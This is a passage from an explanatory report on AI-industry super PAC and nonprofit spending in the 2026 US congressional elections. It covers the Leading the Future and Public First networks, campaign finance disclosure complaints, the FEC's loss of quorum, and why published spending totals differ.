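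The known figures are consistent with the condition but don't settle the question. Public First Action had roughly $60 million from other donors and passed about $25 million to its three super PACs and the Statehouse Fund, so it could have covered those transfers without Anthropic's money. But it would then have had to pay for all its policy work, polling and issue advertising from the same $60 million, and might have given less to the super PACs.

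The tax limit works similarly. If political activity has to stay below half of spending, a nonprofit that spends $60 million can put almost $30 million into elections. Spending another $40 million on education raises that limit to almost $50 million. The $25 million in transfers is below both figures, so Public First Action may not have needed the higher limit. That depends on how much it has spent and whether it had other political costs. Its tax returns should eventually show both, but not who its donors were.

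Anthropic's statements cover what its own dollars may buy. They do not address whether those dollars free others for elections.

The gift may also have helped the super PACs before anyone knew about the condition. Transformer argued that early reports of campaign money, such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), made Public First look like a credible counterweight and may have attracted other donors. Politicians who believed that $20 million was available for advertising had reason to act as if it were, even if they were wrong. That effect should have faded after April, but in September Campaign Legal Center still counted Anthropic among donors who had together given over $180 million in "an open effort to elect candidates", although its gift could not be used for elections.

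### Would stricter rules favour Anthropic?

A company that asks for regulation may want rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. The White House adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of a political agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* traces his complaint to Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium and its support for California's SB 53.

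The suspicion of a commercial motive is plausible because much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed. A company needs people to run tests, write reports and secure its systems whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Large developers can absorb that cost more easily than new ones, and developers that already do this work have less to add.

In its February announcement, Anthropic denied that the policies it supports are for its own benefit, and said that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. SB 53 follows that approach. According to 404 Media, it requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety protocols. A start-up would be exempt until its revenue passed that threshold.

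This answer is convincing for small companies but less so for large competitors. Anthropic also wants the government to curb distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Whatever its effect on national security, a curb would make Anthropic's products harder to copy. On the other hand, a government with the power to block dangerous models could block Anthropic's. OpenAI's support for the New York and California laws also makes it less likely that such rules give Anthropic much of an advantage over its main competitor. Leading the Future's donors have a commercial stake too, and neither side's stake determines whether the policy it supports is good.

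### Guardrails Alliance

Other groups on this side are more hostile to the industry. Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched the super PAC Guardrails Alliance on June 18, 2026, with money from tech employees, labour unions and parents. Thomas said it was "not about matching them dollar for dollar" and called the group a "political home" for people who feared that the industry was trying to buy elections. It campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules.

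*A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the group had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million. Less than two weeks later, the group reported nearly $400,000 in cash to the FEC. It had put $250,000 behind Bores, which explains only a small part of the difference. The $5 million may have included pledges, and the figure deserves the same caution as Leading the Future's fundraising claims.

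In October, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of digital and streaming advertisements against three candidates, its first spending on the general election. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) lists them as the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, whose opponent was a democratic socialist. Leading the Future had backed all three. By targeting candidates from both parties, Guardrails Alliance tried to make the industry's support a political liability in either one. Curi also credits the group with an important part in rallying tech workers, whose pressure came before Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

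### Tomorrow Together

Tomorrow Together supports only Democrats. Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for President Joe Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders, launched the super PAC in September 2026 to show their party that opposing the tech industry wins votes. Flaherty called the first campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy", according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

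That campaign cost $4 million and attacked four House Republicans in competitive districts: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. Some advertisements warned that chatbots could "groom" and manipulate children, then blamed the Republicans for voting to block state safety laws. Others linked the same vote to data centres, job losses and the end of the world.

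Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reports that all four did vote for the moratorium, but as one part of a large budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. The Senate later removed the moratorium, and even its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to do so. The advertisements were therefore right about the vote, though members who supported the bill did not necessarily care about the AI clause.

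The group chose the subject after polling the four districts. Its pollster, Workbench Strategy, found that voters were more concerned about efforts to block state AI rules than about data centres. They also trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by seven to ten points. The group commissioned the polling and gave the results to a reporter, so they are weaker evidence than an independent poll.

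Tomorrow Together also bought $2.5 million of advertising against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). With the House campaign, that makes $6.5 million, the same total the Associated Press gave after the election in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026). Neither the AP report nor Curi's named the group's donors. Ten days after the election, the group announced another $1.1 million for research into how to talk to voters about AI.

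### Where the two camps agree

Leading the Future and Public First have more in common than their advertising suggests. CNBC found that both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. Both want a federal framework and want the United States to stay ahead of China. They also overlap on disclosure by the largest developers. Leading the Future endorsed the final version of New York's RAISE Act, and Anthropic has supported transparency laws in several states. Vlasto denied to CNBC that Leading the Future opposed state laws at all.

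The remaining dispute is largely about whether a federal law should set a minimum or a maximum for state rules. Representative Ted Lieu told CNBC that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal privacy standard as a "floor", which gives every state basic protection and lets any state add to it. A floor would meet much of Public First's demand, but companies could still face different rules in different states, which is the problem Leading the Future wants Congress to solve.

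## The case against AI money in elections

Other critics object to the spending regardless of which AI laws the donors want. They argue that people with a financial stake in AI rules should not pay to elect the legislators who write them. The consumer watchdog Public Citizen took this position the week Leading the Future launched. In *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary*, its co-president Lisa Gilbert called the crypto industry's 2024 campaign a form of corruption and said other technology companies had learned from it that "big spending in politics pays off in lax regulation and faster-moving legislation". In 2026 Public Citizen published an analysis of what it calls "corporate supremacist" super PACs, a type of committee that Sledge traces to Fairshake.

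### Pledges against one network

Most organised opposition targets Leading the Future alone. On June 10, 2026, the progressive group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that uses FEC filings to show which candidates the network supports and opposes. Common Dreams reports that the site covered 21 races at launch.

The organisers of QuitGPT, a consumer boycott of ChatGPT, went further and asked politicians to pledge to reject the network's support. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York among the signatories. More than 50 organisations back the pledge, including Indivisible, the Sunrise Movement and End Citizens United.

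A politician can sign this pledge and still welcome advertising from Public First. Markey, Casar and Ryan all aimed their statements at Leading the Future or its donors. Voters of Tomorrow, one of the organisations behind the pledge, warned that elections could become "proxy wars between AI companies competing for influence, data, and political access". That description covers both Leading the Future and Public First, but the group called only for the defeat of "OpenAI and Palantir's SuperPAC". A pledge to refuse support from both networks would fit the warning better.

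The label "OpenAI and Palantir's SuperPAC" is also inaccurate, since the network's filings show no gifts from either company.

Refusing a super PAC's support is largely symbolic. Candidates who have signed the pledge have no money to return, and although they can disown an advertisement, they can't take it off the air. The organisers say they want to make Leading the Future "toxic", and public refusals may be enough to do that.

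### Does the money buy access?

Politicians who owe their seats to an industry's advertising have a reason to listen to that industry. Cooper (2026), writing in The American Prospect, points to the "big package of deregulation" that the crypto industry won after its 2024 campaign.

Colin McGlynn, who advises Demand Progress on AI policy, makes a similar argument about Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who says some regulation is necessary. By June, Think Big had spent more than $982,000 supporting Torres. McGlynn said that candidates who take money from people opposed to all regulation have "lost credibility".

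The networks can reply that they support people who already agree with them. Torres, for example, introduced a bill aimed at "unleashing AI innovation" in 2025, the year before the primary. McGlynn also overstates the donors' position, since Leading the Future has endorsed the final version of New York's RAISE Act.

Money can buy access without changing anyone's mind. A member of Congress may vote as before and still show a donor's lobbyist an early draft of a bill, or grant a meeting that a smaller group would not get. FEC filings do not record such favours, so spending data cannot settle the argument.

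The networks also have a constitutional defence. The Supreme Court has treated limits on campaign spending as limits on speech since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. In *Citizens United* it added that influence over officials, or access to them, does not make those officials corrupt. The court went further in June 2026, voting 6–3 to strike down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, according to Techdirt's *dark money*, a collection of critical articles. Congress therefore could not ban AI super PACs by ordinary legislation unless the court reversed its position. The same reasoning protects gifts from both Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei.

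The First Amendment does not protect secrecy about political spending as strongly as it protects the spending itself. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules because they help voters make informed decisions. Critics therefore have a much stronger legal case for requiring disclosure than for ending the spending.

### Does it frighten legislators?

Leading the Future has been open about wanting to deter politicians. Critics say its campaign against Alex Bores leads other legislators to drop or soften bills before the network spends any money against them.

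Such decisions are hard to document. *The Influence Machine*, an essay on Substack, repeats a claim that advisers are telling members of Congress to avoid positions in favour of AI safety. The claim comes from unnamed policy contacts, through an analysis on the website LessWrong, so it is weak evidence. New York enacted the RAISE Act despite the threat, four months after the network's launch, and no evidence shows that fear of the super PAC led the governor to have the bill softened.

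Public First responds to the threat by spending money to defend legislators who back safeguards. Someone who wants AI money out of politics can object that a legislator who needs one network's help to survive the other's attack still depends on AI donors. Public First can reply that the alternative is to leave that legislator undefended, since no law or pledge will make Leading the Future stop.

### What the advertisements told voters

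An advertisement has to name the committee that paid for it, but viewers cannot tell from names like Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC that the money is connected to AI. Often they cannot tell from the content either. Koltai's Bellingcat investigation, published the day before the election, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. The examples she published come from Google's public archive of political advertising and cover January 1 to October 23, 2026. She used FEC filings to trace the money behind them.

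She found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. The study covered online video, so it can't show whether the groups mentioned AI more in direct mail and text messages. Political Bytes (2026), a news digest, had described the same pattern in February, when advertisements in the early primaries were about immigration and health care. Some in Illinois praised Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act.

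Both networks also tailored their message to the audience, with advertisements for and against MAGA. The Texas advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" came closest to the sponsor's real interest. It mentioned his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026), but did not explicitly mention AI.

There were exceptions on both sides, such as the attack on Bores over the RAISE Act and Public First Action's advertisements thanking politicians for their records on AI.

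Cooper attributes the silence to AI's unpopularity. He cites an NBC News poll in which 56 percent of respondents viewed AI negatively, and a Heatmap News poll in which Americans opposed data centres by 71 percent to 21. He argues that an industry this unpopular will attack its opponents over something else. This could explain Leading the Future's choices but not Public First's, since polls show that most people want the safeguards Public First supports. Both networks probably chose the subjects they expected to win votes, as interest groups in other industries do.

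Critics complain that viewers of the advertisements could not tell why the sponsor cared who won. The advertisements may still have been accurate about the candidates. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said in February that the debate over AI was still at an early stage and would evolve over future elections.

Wired reported in May that Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, had paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says the posts did not disclose who had paid for them.

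### The two Delaware companies

On May 5, Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint against Think Big and American Mission over what a super PAC must disclose when a firm it pays hires someone else to do the work. Federal law requires a committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose of each payment.

In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that the campaign did not have to list the firms its media consultant paid. The consultant's company was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, the two had negotiated their contract at arm's length, and the company expected to have other clients.

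The FEC has not allowed this when the payee was really part of the campaign or only passed the money on. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, paid for automated phone calls through his campaign's media firm to hide his use of a company with ties to the white supremacist David Duke. The media firm had no part in the calls, and the case ended in a settlement over a knowing violation of the law.

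Campaign Legal Center argues that the two Delaware companies fail the Mondale test:

| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Company paid | Lantern Production Consultants | Summit Ridge Media Group |
| Share of the super PAC's spending, by the end of April | 96.8 percent | 94.4 percent |
| Services reported | Polling, research, television, direct mail, consulting and others | Advertising production and placement, text messages, website services and others |
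| Other known clients | None | American Mission Florida |
| Total paid by late October | $21.3 million | $17.4 million |

The October totals add up to $38.7 million, more than three times the sum in Campaign Legal Center's complaint. They come from The Intercept's analysis, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). The super PACs did not change their practice after the complaint was filed. In a July report to the FEC, American Mission listed Summit Ridge as the recipient of two payments for a race in Wyoming, $48,952 for text messages and $7,500 for media production.

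Neither company has a website, and a new firm with one or two clients would not normally offer so many specialised services, so other firms probably did much of the work. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Campaign Legal Center does not identify any of those firms or anyone who runs either company.

The complaint also appears to count the $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz twice, but that mistake does not affect the allegation about vendors.

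A polling firm's identity can help reveal illegal coordination. A firm that works for both a candidate and a super PAC supporting that candidate can pass plans between them. Journalists and regulators look for shared vendors in the filings, but they cannot identify them if the filings name only an intermediary.

There are also less serious reasons for secrecy. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that vendors may want to avoid public criticism for helping opponents of AI regulation. Political consultants usually work for one party, and working for a network that supports both could lose them clients. The practice is not limited to AI groups. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against Lead Left PAC, which spent money in Democratic primaries, and against Brandon Herrera, a candidate for Congress in Texas.

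### Is the arrangement lawful?

Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, and Bloomberg Government reports that both super PACs say they comply with campaign finance law. Three FEC commissioners took a view of the law in 2022 that would help the super PACs. They voted to dismiss a similar complaint about a Trump campaign committee, saying that a committee has to report subcontractors only when the company it pays is "merely a conduit" for the intended recipient.

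Under that test, the super PACs might win if Lantern and Summit Ridge managed the work themselves, as a builder hires and supervises electricians, but could lose if the companies only forwarded the money. The companies' contracts and bank records would probably show which happened, but outsiders cannot obtain them without an investigation or a lawsuit.

Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued the FEC over the Trump decision and warned that the decision would encourage future campaigns to hide payments in the same way. The case was still on appeal when the group filed its complaint against the AI super PACs four years later.

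### An agency without a quorum

The FEC could not investigate the complaint before the election. It needs four commissioners to act and has had too few since May 1, 2025. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that the commission could not open investigations, issue fines, write rules or give formal legal guidance. Staff kept processing and publishing filings, so the public could still follow the spending.

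Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee did not question them until November 17, two weeks after the election, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*. The committee approved them along party lines on December 1 and sent the nominations to the full Senate. Republicans have until early January, when Democrats take over the majority, to confirm them.

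Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, expects the nominees to be confirmed. They would inherit a backlog of more than 300 cases, almost a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing a claim. The complaint against the AI super PACs is less likely to run out of time, because their payments to the Delaware companies began in late 2025 and the limit would not start to apply until late 2030.

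A quorum would not guarantee an investigation. The FEC would have two Democrats and two Republicans, and opening a case takes four votes, so any one commissioner could block it. Writing as the agency's chair in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, Broussard (2026) said the FEC should ideally have six members, "but we'll take four".

The rules have stayed in force throughout. The Congressional Research Service notes that a restored FEC can enforce them later and that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. People who file complaints can also go to court if the FEC fails to act in time, as The Fulcrum explained during an earlier loss of quorum. But Campaign Legal Center's experience with the Trump case suggests this could take years.

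### A different gap at Public First

Voters cannot learn who gave the money that Public First Action passed to its super PACs. Anthropic, the group's best-known donor, barred the use of its own gifts in elections. The Leading the Future network instead withholds the names of the firms that produced its super PACs' advertising.

Public First Action does not name its donors, which is legal, but Campaign Legal Center accuses Think Big and American Mission of breaking an existing rule. The allegation against Leading the Future, if true, is therefore more serious legally.

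Public First's disclosure gap probably matters more to voters, because they can judge an advertisement sponsor's motives better by knowing who paid than by knowing who bought the airtime. Build American AI leaves the same gap in Leading the Future's network.

A working FEC could make Think Big and American Mission name their vendors under current law if four commissioners agreed that the companies were only intermediaries. Congress would probably have to change the law to make either nonprofit name all its donors, though either one could publish its donor list voluntarily.

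## How much was spent, and why the October counts differed

The super PACs in the two networks reported $62.8 million of independent expenditures on congressional races through November 11, 2026. The Leading the Future network accounted for $36.0 million and the Public First network for $26.8 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, part of a website that sorts FEC filings by political issue. Other published totals ranged from just under $15 million to $79 million. Most of that spread arises because the totals cover different elections and groups and end on different dates. A disagreement about how much safeguards groups spent on the general election is harder to explain.

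### The published counts

CNBC counted only spending on general election races and, using FEC filings as of October 20, found nearly $15 million, about $8 million from pro-development groups and $6.9 million from safeguards groups. Sledge, writing for The Intercept, also used FEC records but counted only the Leading the Future and Public First networks, and separated out the $50.7 million they had spent on primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future's network had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and Public First's had spent $1.1 million.

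In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, a Newsweek article covering the whole cycle, Rouhandeh (2026) sorted the groups into AI boosters and AI skeptics. The boosters had made more than $29 million in independent expenditures and the skeptics $21 million. Tech Influence Watch, which tracks industry money, counted $79 million across 68 seats. In early summer, OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, had counted $43.3 million from AI-focused super PACs, according to a radio report carried by WYSU (2026).

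| Count | Cut-off | Elections | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets, in WYSU | Early summer | Whole cycle so far | AI-focused super PACs | $43.3 million |
| CNBC | October 20 | General election | Both sides | Nearly $15 million |
| Sledge | October 26 | Primaries | The two networks | $50.7 million |
| Sledge | October 26 | General election | The two networks | $8.5 million |
| Rouhandeh | Late October | Whole cycle, apparently without one large primary | Both sides | About $50 million |
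| Tech Influence Watch | Autumn | 68 seats | AI groups | $79 million |
| PaidForPolitics | November 11 | Whole cycle | The two networks | $62.8 million |

### Primaries or the whole cycle

The counts differ mainly because of which elections they cover. Sledge's figures for primaries and the general election add up to $59.2 million, 86 percent of which was spent on primaries. CNBC's total and a whole-cycle total could both be right even though they differ by a factor of four.

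Committees must label each independent expenditure they report with the election it concerns, such as a primary, a runoff or the general election. Anyone counting general election spending can use these labels or the payment dates. The two methods usually agree, but if a committee picks the wrong label, a count based on labels can assign the payment to the wrong election.

### The cut-off date

Spending by AI super PACs grew so quickly that a count could be out of date within weeks. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put spending by the Public First super PACs at $3.48 million in the spring of 2026. OpenSecrets put it at $16.6 million by early summer, and PaidForPolitics put it at $26.8 million by November 11. Spending by Leading the Future's network grew more steadily. Citation Needed reported $24.7 million in early July, about two-thirds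 of the November total.

In late October, even a few days' difference in cut-off dates affected the counts. Building the Future, the newest super PAC in the Leading the Future network, started advertising in mid-October and eventually spent $2.51 million. Gold reported the $2.5 million Senate campaign by Tomorrow Together, the Democratic safeguards super PAC, on October 23, three days after CNBC's cut-off.

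The cut-off date probably also explains why PaidForPolitics has a higher total than Sledge. The difference is $3.6 million over 16 days, including the last week of the campaign, which is plausible for two networks that still had money. Sledge and PaidForPolitics may also have classified a few payments differently.

### Which groups belong in the total

PaidForPolitics lists three pro-development committees, Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission, but omits Building the Future. Citation Needed reports that the Leading the Future network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, while PaidForPolitics lists $16.3 million for American Mission, the network's Republican arm. The $2.5 million difference is almost exactly what Building the Future spent. The omission probably also explains why Rouhandeh credits Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina with $4.5 million from AI groups,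 while PaidForPolitics shows $2.3 million.

Newsweek's totals must also have left out Alex Bores of New York, a larger omission. Public First's Democratic arm alone spent $15.0 million supporting Bores, but Rouhandeh names only Valerie Foushee and Carlos De La Cruz of Texas as candidates who received more than $1 million in support from skeptic groups. The analysis may have excluded Bores because the primary had already ended that campaign.

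The arithmetic supports this for both sides. PaidForPolitics reports that Public First's super PACs spent $25.3 million supporting candidates. Subtracting the money for Bores leaves $10.3 million, compared with the $11 million of support from skeptic groups that Rouhandeh reports. For the pro-development groups, subtracting the $8.2 million spent attacking Bores from the $36.0 million and adding Building the Future's spending gives $30.3 million, close to Newsweek's "over $29 million".

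Newsweek's count, which leaves out that race, shows the boosters outspending the skeptics by more than $8 million. With the New York money included, the two sides are nearly even, at about $38 million for the boosters and about $36 million for the skeptics.

Rouhandeh also reports in Newsweek that skeptic groups spent nearly $10 million against candidates. Public First's super PACs spent only $1.4 million that way in the whole cycle, so most of the money came from other groups on the safeguards side. Tomorrow Together's two campaigns cost $6.5 million, and Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of attack advertising in October, which brings the total to $9.1 million. Newsweek almost certainly counted all three, so its definition of an AI group was wider than Sledge's.

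A similar calculation gives a rough check on Tech Influence Watch's $79 million total. The two networks' $62.8 million, Building the Future's $2.5 million and Tomorrow Together's $6.5 million come to $71.8 million. Guardrails Alliance adds about $1.5 million, including its earlier spending for Bores, and a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen adds nearly $2 million. That makes about $75 million, which is $4 million short. Other committees in the New York primary could account for some of the difference, since Jenkins put AI groups' support for Bores at nearly $19 million. This explanation works only if Tech Influence Watch's total runs to about election day, because an earlier cut-off would leave a larger gap.

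A count could also include ordinary company PACs, which PaidForPolitics lists separately, with $2.4 million given directly to campaigns. Google's PAC gave $893,000 of that and Anthropic's gave $62,000. Adding them would barely change the total, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have many interests in Washington besides AI.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Disbursements are the easiest figures to misread because they include transfers between committees. PaidForPolitics lists $47.0 million in transfers by the Leading the Future network separately and excludes them from its spending total.

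Adding those transfers to the $36.0 million of independent expenditures gives $83.0 million, but this total counts most of the advertising money twice, once when the parent committee transferred it and again when its party arms spent it.

Money in the Public First network could also be double-counted, and it moves through an extra step. The nonprofit Public First Action gave $24.3 million to the three super PACs, and Public First PAC then passed $4.3 million to the two party arms. PaidForPolitics leaves out that $4.3 million too. Adding both sets of transfers to the $26.8 million spent on advertising would give a total of $55.4 million.

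Even without transfers, disbursements exceed independent expenditures because committees also pay for things like polling and consultants. Think Big and American Mission had paid their two Delaware companies $38.7 million by late October, while their independent expenditures through November 11 were $36.0 million. Either total could be reported as the groups' spending. The $2.7 million difference may include research and other services that did not involve asking people to vote for anyone.

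### Races for state office

FEC filings leave out most spending on state elections, because committees report it to state agencies. For example, The Texas Tribune found that a Meta-backed super PAC spent $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas. That money does not appear in a count of spending on races for Congress, even though the ads ran in the same season as American Mission's.

The missing amount is large. California Leads and Grow California alone spent $41 million, about two-thirds of what the two national networks spent on Congress. But Grow California's donors have interests in crypto and taxes as well as AI, so any state total depends on how much of the group's spending is counted as AI money. No one has published a national total that accounts for this and removes the overlap between Meta's committees and the groups they may have funded.

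### Gifts, and advertisements made with AI

Campaign Legal Center said in September that AI companies and donors had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits. This higher figure counts donations, which a group can save, return or spend on something other than elections.

Campaign Legal Center's total of $180 million may be the sum of $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million from the Brockmans, $40 million from Anthropic and the $65 million that Meta committed to state politics. If so, at most $115 million of it was left for candidates, because Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections and Meta took back $25 million.

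*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported another large figure in October, but it covers what campaigns had spent on advertisements made with AI tools, not what the AI industry had spent to advance its political goals. The total could include spending by a candidate who had received no money from an AI group, and it would exclude an advertisement that Think Big filmed with a human crew.

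### CNBC and The Intercept on safeguards groups

CNBC reported that safeguards groups had spent $6.9 million on the general election by October 20. Sledge reported that Public First spent nothing on the general election until shortly before October 26 and had spent only $1.1 million by that date, $5.8 million less than CNBC's earlier count.

Spending by other groups could explain most of the $6.9 million difference, because Sledge counted only the two networks, while CNBC referred to safeguards groups in general. On October 13, a week before CNBC's cut-off, Raw Story described Tomorrow Together's $4 million campaign against four House Republicans. That campaign alone would account for more than half of the difference.

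Curi and Raw Story were describing the same $4 million campaign in four House districts, although Curi presented it as new on October 29. Two such campaigns and the Senate campaign would have cost Tomorrow Together $10.5 million, but the Associated Press put the group's final total at $6.5 million after the election.

The published totals are not detailed enough to explain the remaining $2.9 million. If Tomorrow Together had reported its Senate advertising by October 20, its spending would come to $6.5 million, only $400,000 below CNBC's figure. But three days later Gold reported that the group was moving into Senate races, so its first Senate filings may have come too late. Adding Guardrails Alliance's $1.2 million would bring the House campaign to $5.2 million, and Public First's $1.1 million would bring it to $6.3 million. But the last sum counts only if Public First spent it before CNBC's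 cut-off, which is hard to reconcile with Sledge's timing.

Several combinations come close to $6.9 million, so a near match proves little. CNBC's figure for the other side is some independent evidence that it used a wider list of groups. CNBC put spending by pro-development groups at about $8 million on October 20, while Sledge put spending by Leading the Future's network at $7.4 million six days later. Reported spending should not fall unless a committee corrects its filings. CNBC may have included early spending by Building the Future that Sledge left out.

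The other possible explanation is that Public First spent more on the general election than Sledge found. Houghtaling (2026) reported in *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race* on September 11 that super PACs backed by Anthropic were spending heavily on an Ohio House race involving the Republican representative Max Miller. That description of the funding is loose, given the condition on Anthropic's gifts, but the date matters more because Ohio had held its primaries in May. Money spent on a House race there in September was therefore general election money, however it was labeled in the filing.

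That report conflicts with Sledge's account unless Public First's super PACs chose a different election label or the nonprofit paid for advertisements that did not expressly tell people how to vote. PaidForPolitics shows the same amount of general election spending by Public First's super PACs that Sledge found, $1.1 million, but this does not resolve the conflict. PaidForPolitics' figure covers only races with a declared winner, and if both counts relied on the committees' own labels, both would miss a mislabelled payment.

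But labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Public First super PACs spent $26.8 million in total, including $15.0 million for Bores in the primary, which left $11.8 million for every other race in the cycle. For the network alone to account for CNBC's figure, it would have had to label another $5.8 million of general election spending as something else, almost half of that remainder. The network also had little money left for spending that PaidForPolitics could have missed. Its two party arms had received about $27.6 million from the nonprofit and Public First PAC, and they reported spending nearly all of it.

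Tomorrow Together and perhaps Guardrails Alliance are the most likely explanation for most of the $5.8 million. The Ohio spending may account for some of the rest. Only the list of committees included in CNBC's total could show whether this is right.

Pro-development groups outspent safeguards groups by almost seven to one in the general election according to Sledge's figures alone, but spending was closer to even according to CNBC's. Sledge's figures are better for judging Public First, and CNBC's for judging the wider campaign for safeguards.

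The groups' spending on the whole general election comes to roughly $19 million. Safeguards groups account for $8.8 million (Public First $1.1 million, Tomorrow Together $6.5 million and Guardrails Alliance $1.2 million). Pro-development groups account for $9.9 million (Leading the Future $7.4 million and Building the Future $2.5 million), assuming that Sledge left out the newer committee. Some of the total is based on announced budgets, and it excludes anything the two main networks added after October 26.

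### Why Leading the Future's fundraising claims exceed its receipts

Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but filings for that year showed $50.8 million. In April 2026, Axios reported that the group and its affiliates claimed more than $140 million. By then, the super PACs had received about $75.8 million, including $25 million in the first quarter. The gap was about $74 million at the end of 2025 and $64 million in April.

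Promised money probably explains much of the first gap. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million on February 11, 2026. The second gift would explain part of the gap if Leading the Future had already counted it in December. The group had also said the Brockmans would give $50 million, and they had given half. Counting both promises raises the 2025 total from $50.8 million to $100.8 million and leaves $24.2 million unexplained.

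By April the filings included the second gift from the two investors, so the gap narrowed even though the claim had grown. Subtracting the Brockmans' unpaid $25 million from the gap leaves about $39 million. The most obvious place for that money is the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. It had about $50 million on hand in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), and planned to spend it on a campaign for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

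Given these sums, the claims could have been true if they counted money promised or given to any part of the network. This is unproven, because some of the nonprofit's $50 million may have arrived after April and the group has not published a breakdown. Brockman later withdrew the second $25 million, so if the $140 million included it, that part never arrived. Politicians who took the announcements to mean money for election advertising would have overestimated the threat by tens of millions of dollars.

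Public First's claims are even harder to check. Its nonprofit said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Anthropic's second gift in July would have brought that to at least $100 million. FEC filings show $24.3 million that the nonprofit passed to its super PACs and a few million dollars more that Public First PAC raised from named donors. The filings therefore confirm less than a third of Public First's total, compared with more than half of what Leading the Future said it had raised. Both networks keep the rest in nonprofits, so these gaps are not evidence that either network's claim is false.

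### Which figure to use

AI money made up a much larger share of outside spending in primaries than in the general election. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* counts $777.4 million of outside money in primaries for Congress, and Sledge's figure of $50.7 million for AI money is about 6.5 percent of that. Outside groups spent $3.2 billion on general election races that had a declared winner by November 13, and AI groups spent an estimated $19 million of it, or about 0.6 percent. One crypto super PAC, Defend American Jobs, spent $72.5 million on those races, more than both AI networks spent on Congress in the whole cycle.

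| Question | Best figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What did the two networks spend on races for Congress? | $62.8 million, or $65.3 million with Building the Future | PaidForPolitics and Transformer |
| How much of that went to primaries? | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| What did the two networks spend on the general election? | $8.5 million by October 26 | Sledge |
| What did all AI groups spend on the general election? | About $19 million | Estimate from filings and announced budgets |
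| What did all AI groups spend on races for Congress? | $75 million to $79 million | The sum of known groups, and Tech Influence Watch |
| Which network spent more? | Leading the Future, by about $12 million with Building the Future | PaidForPolitics and Transformer |
| Which side spent more, counting every group? | Roughly even, at about $37 million to $39 million each | Estimate from the same sources |
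| How much did Leading the Future's super PACs raise? | $75.8 million by early July | Citation Needed |
| How much did Public First raise? | $80 million by the end of June, by its own account | Axios |

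## The New York primary that drew the most AI money

More than a third of what AI groups spent on races for Congress went into the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, held on June 23, 2026. The district is a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan that covers the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side and Midtown. Its representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring after more than 30 years in Congress.

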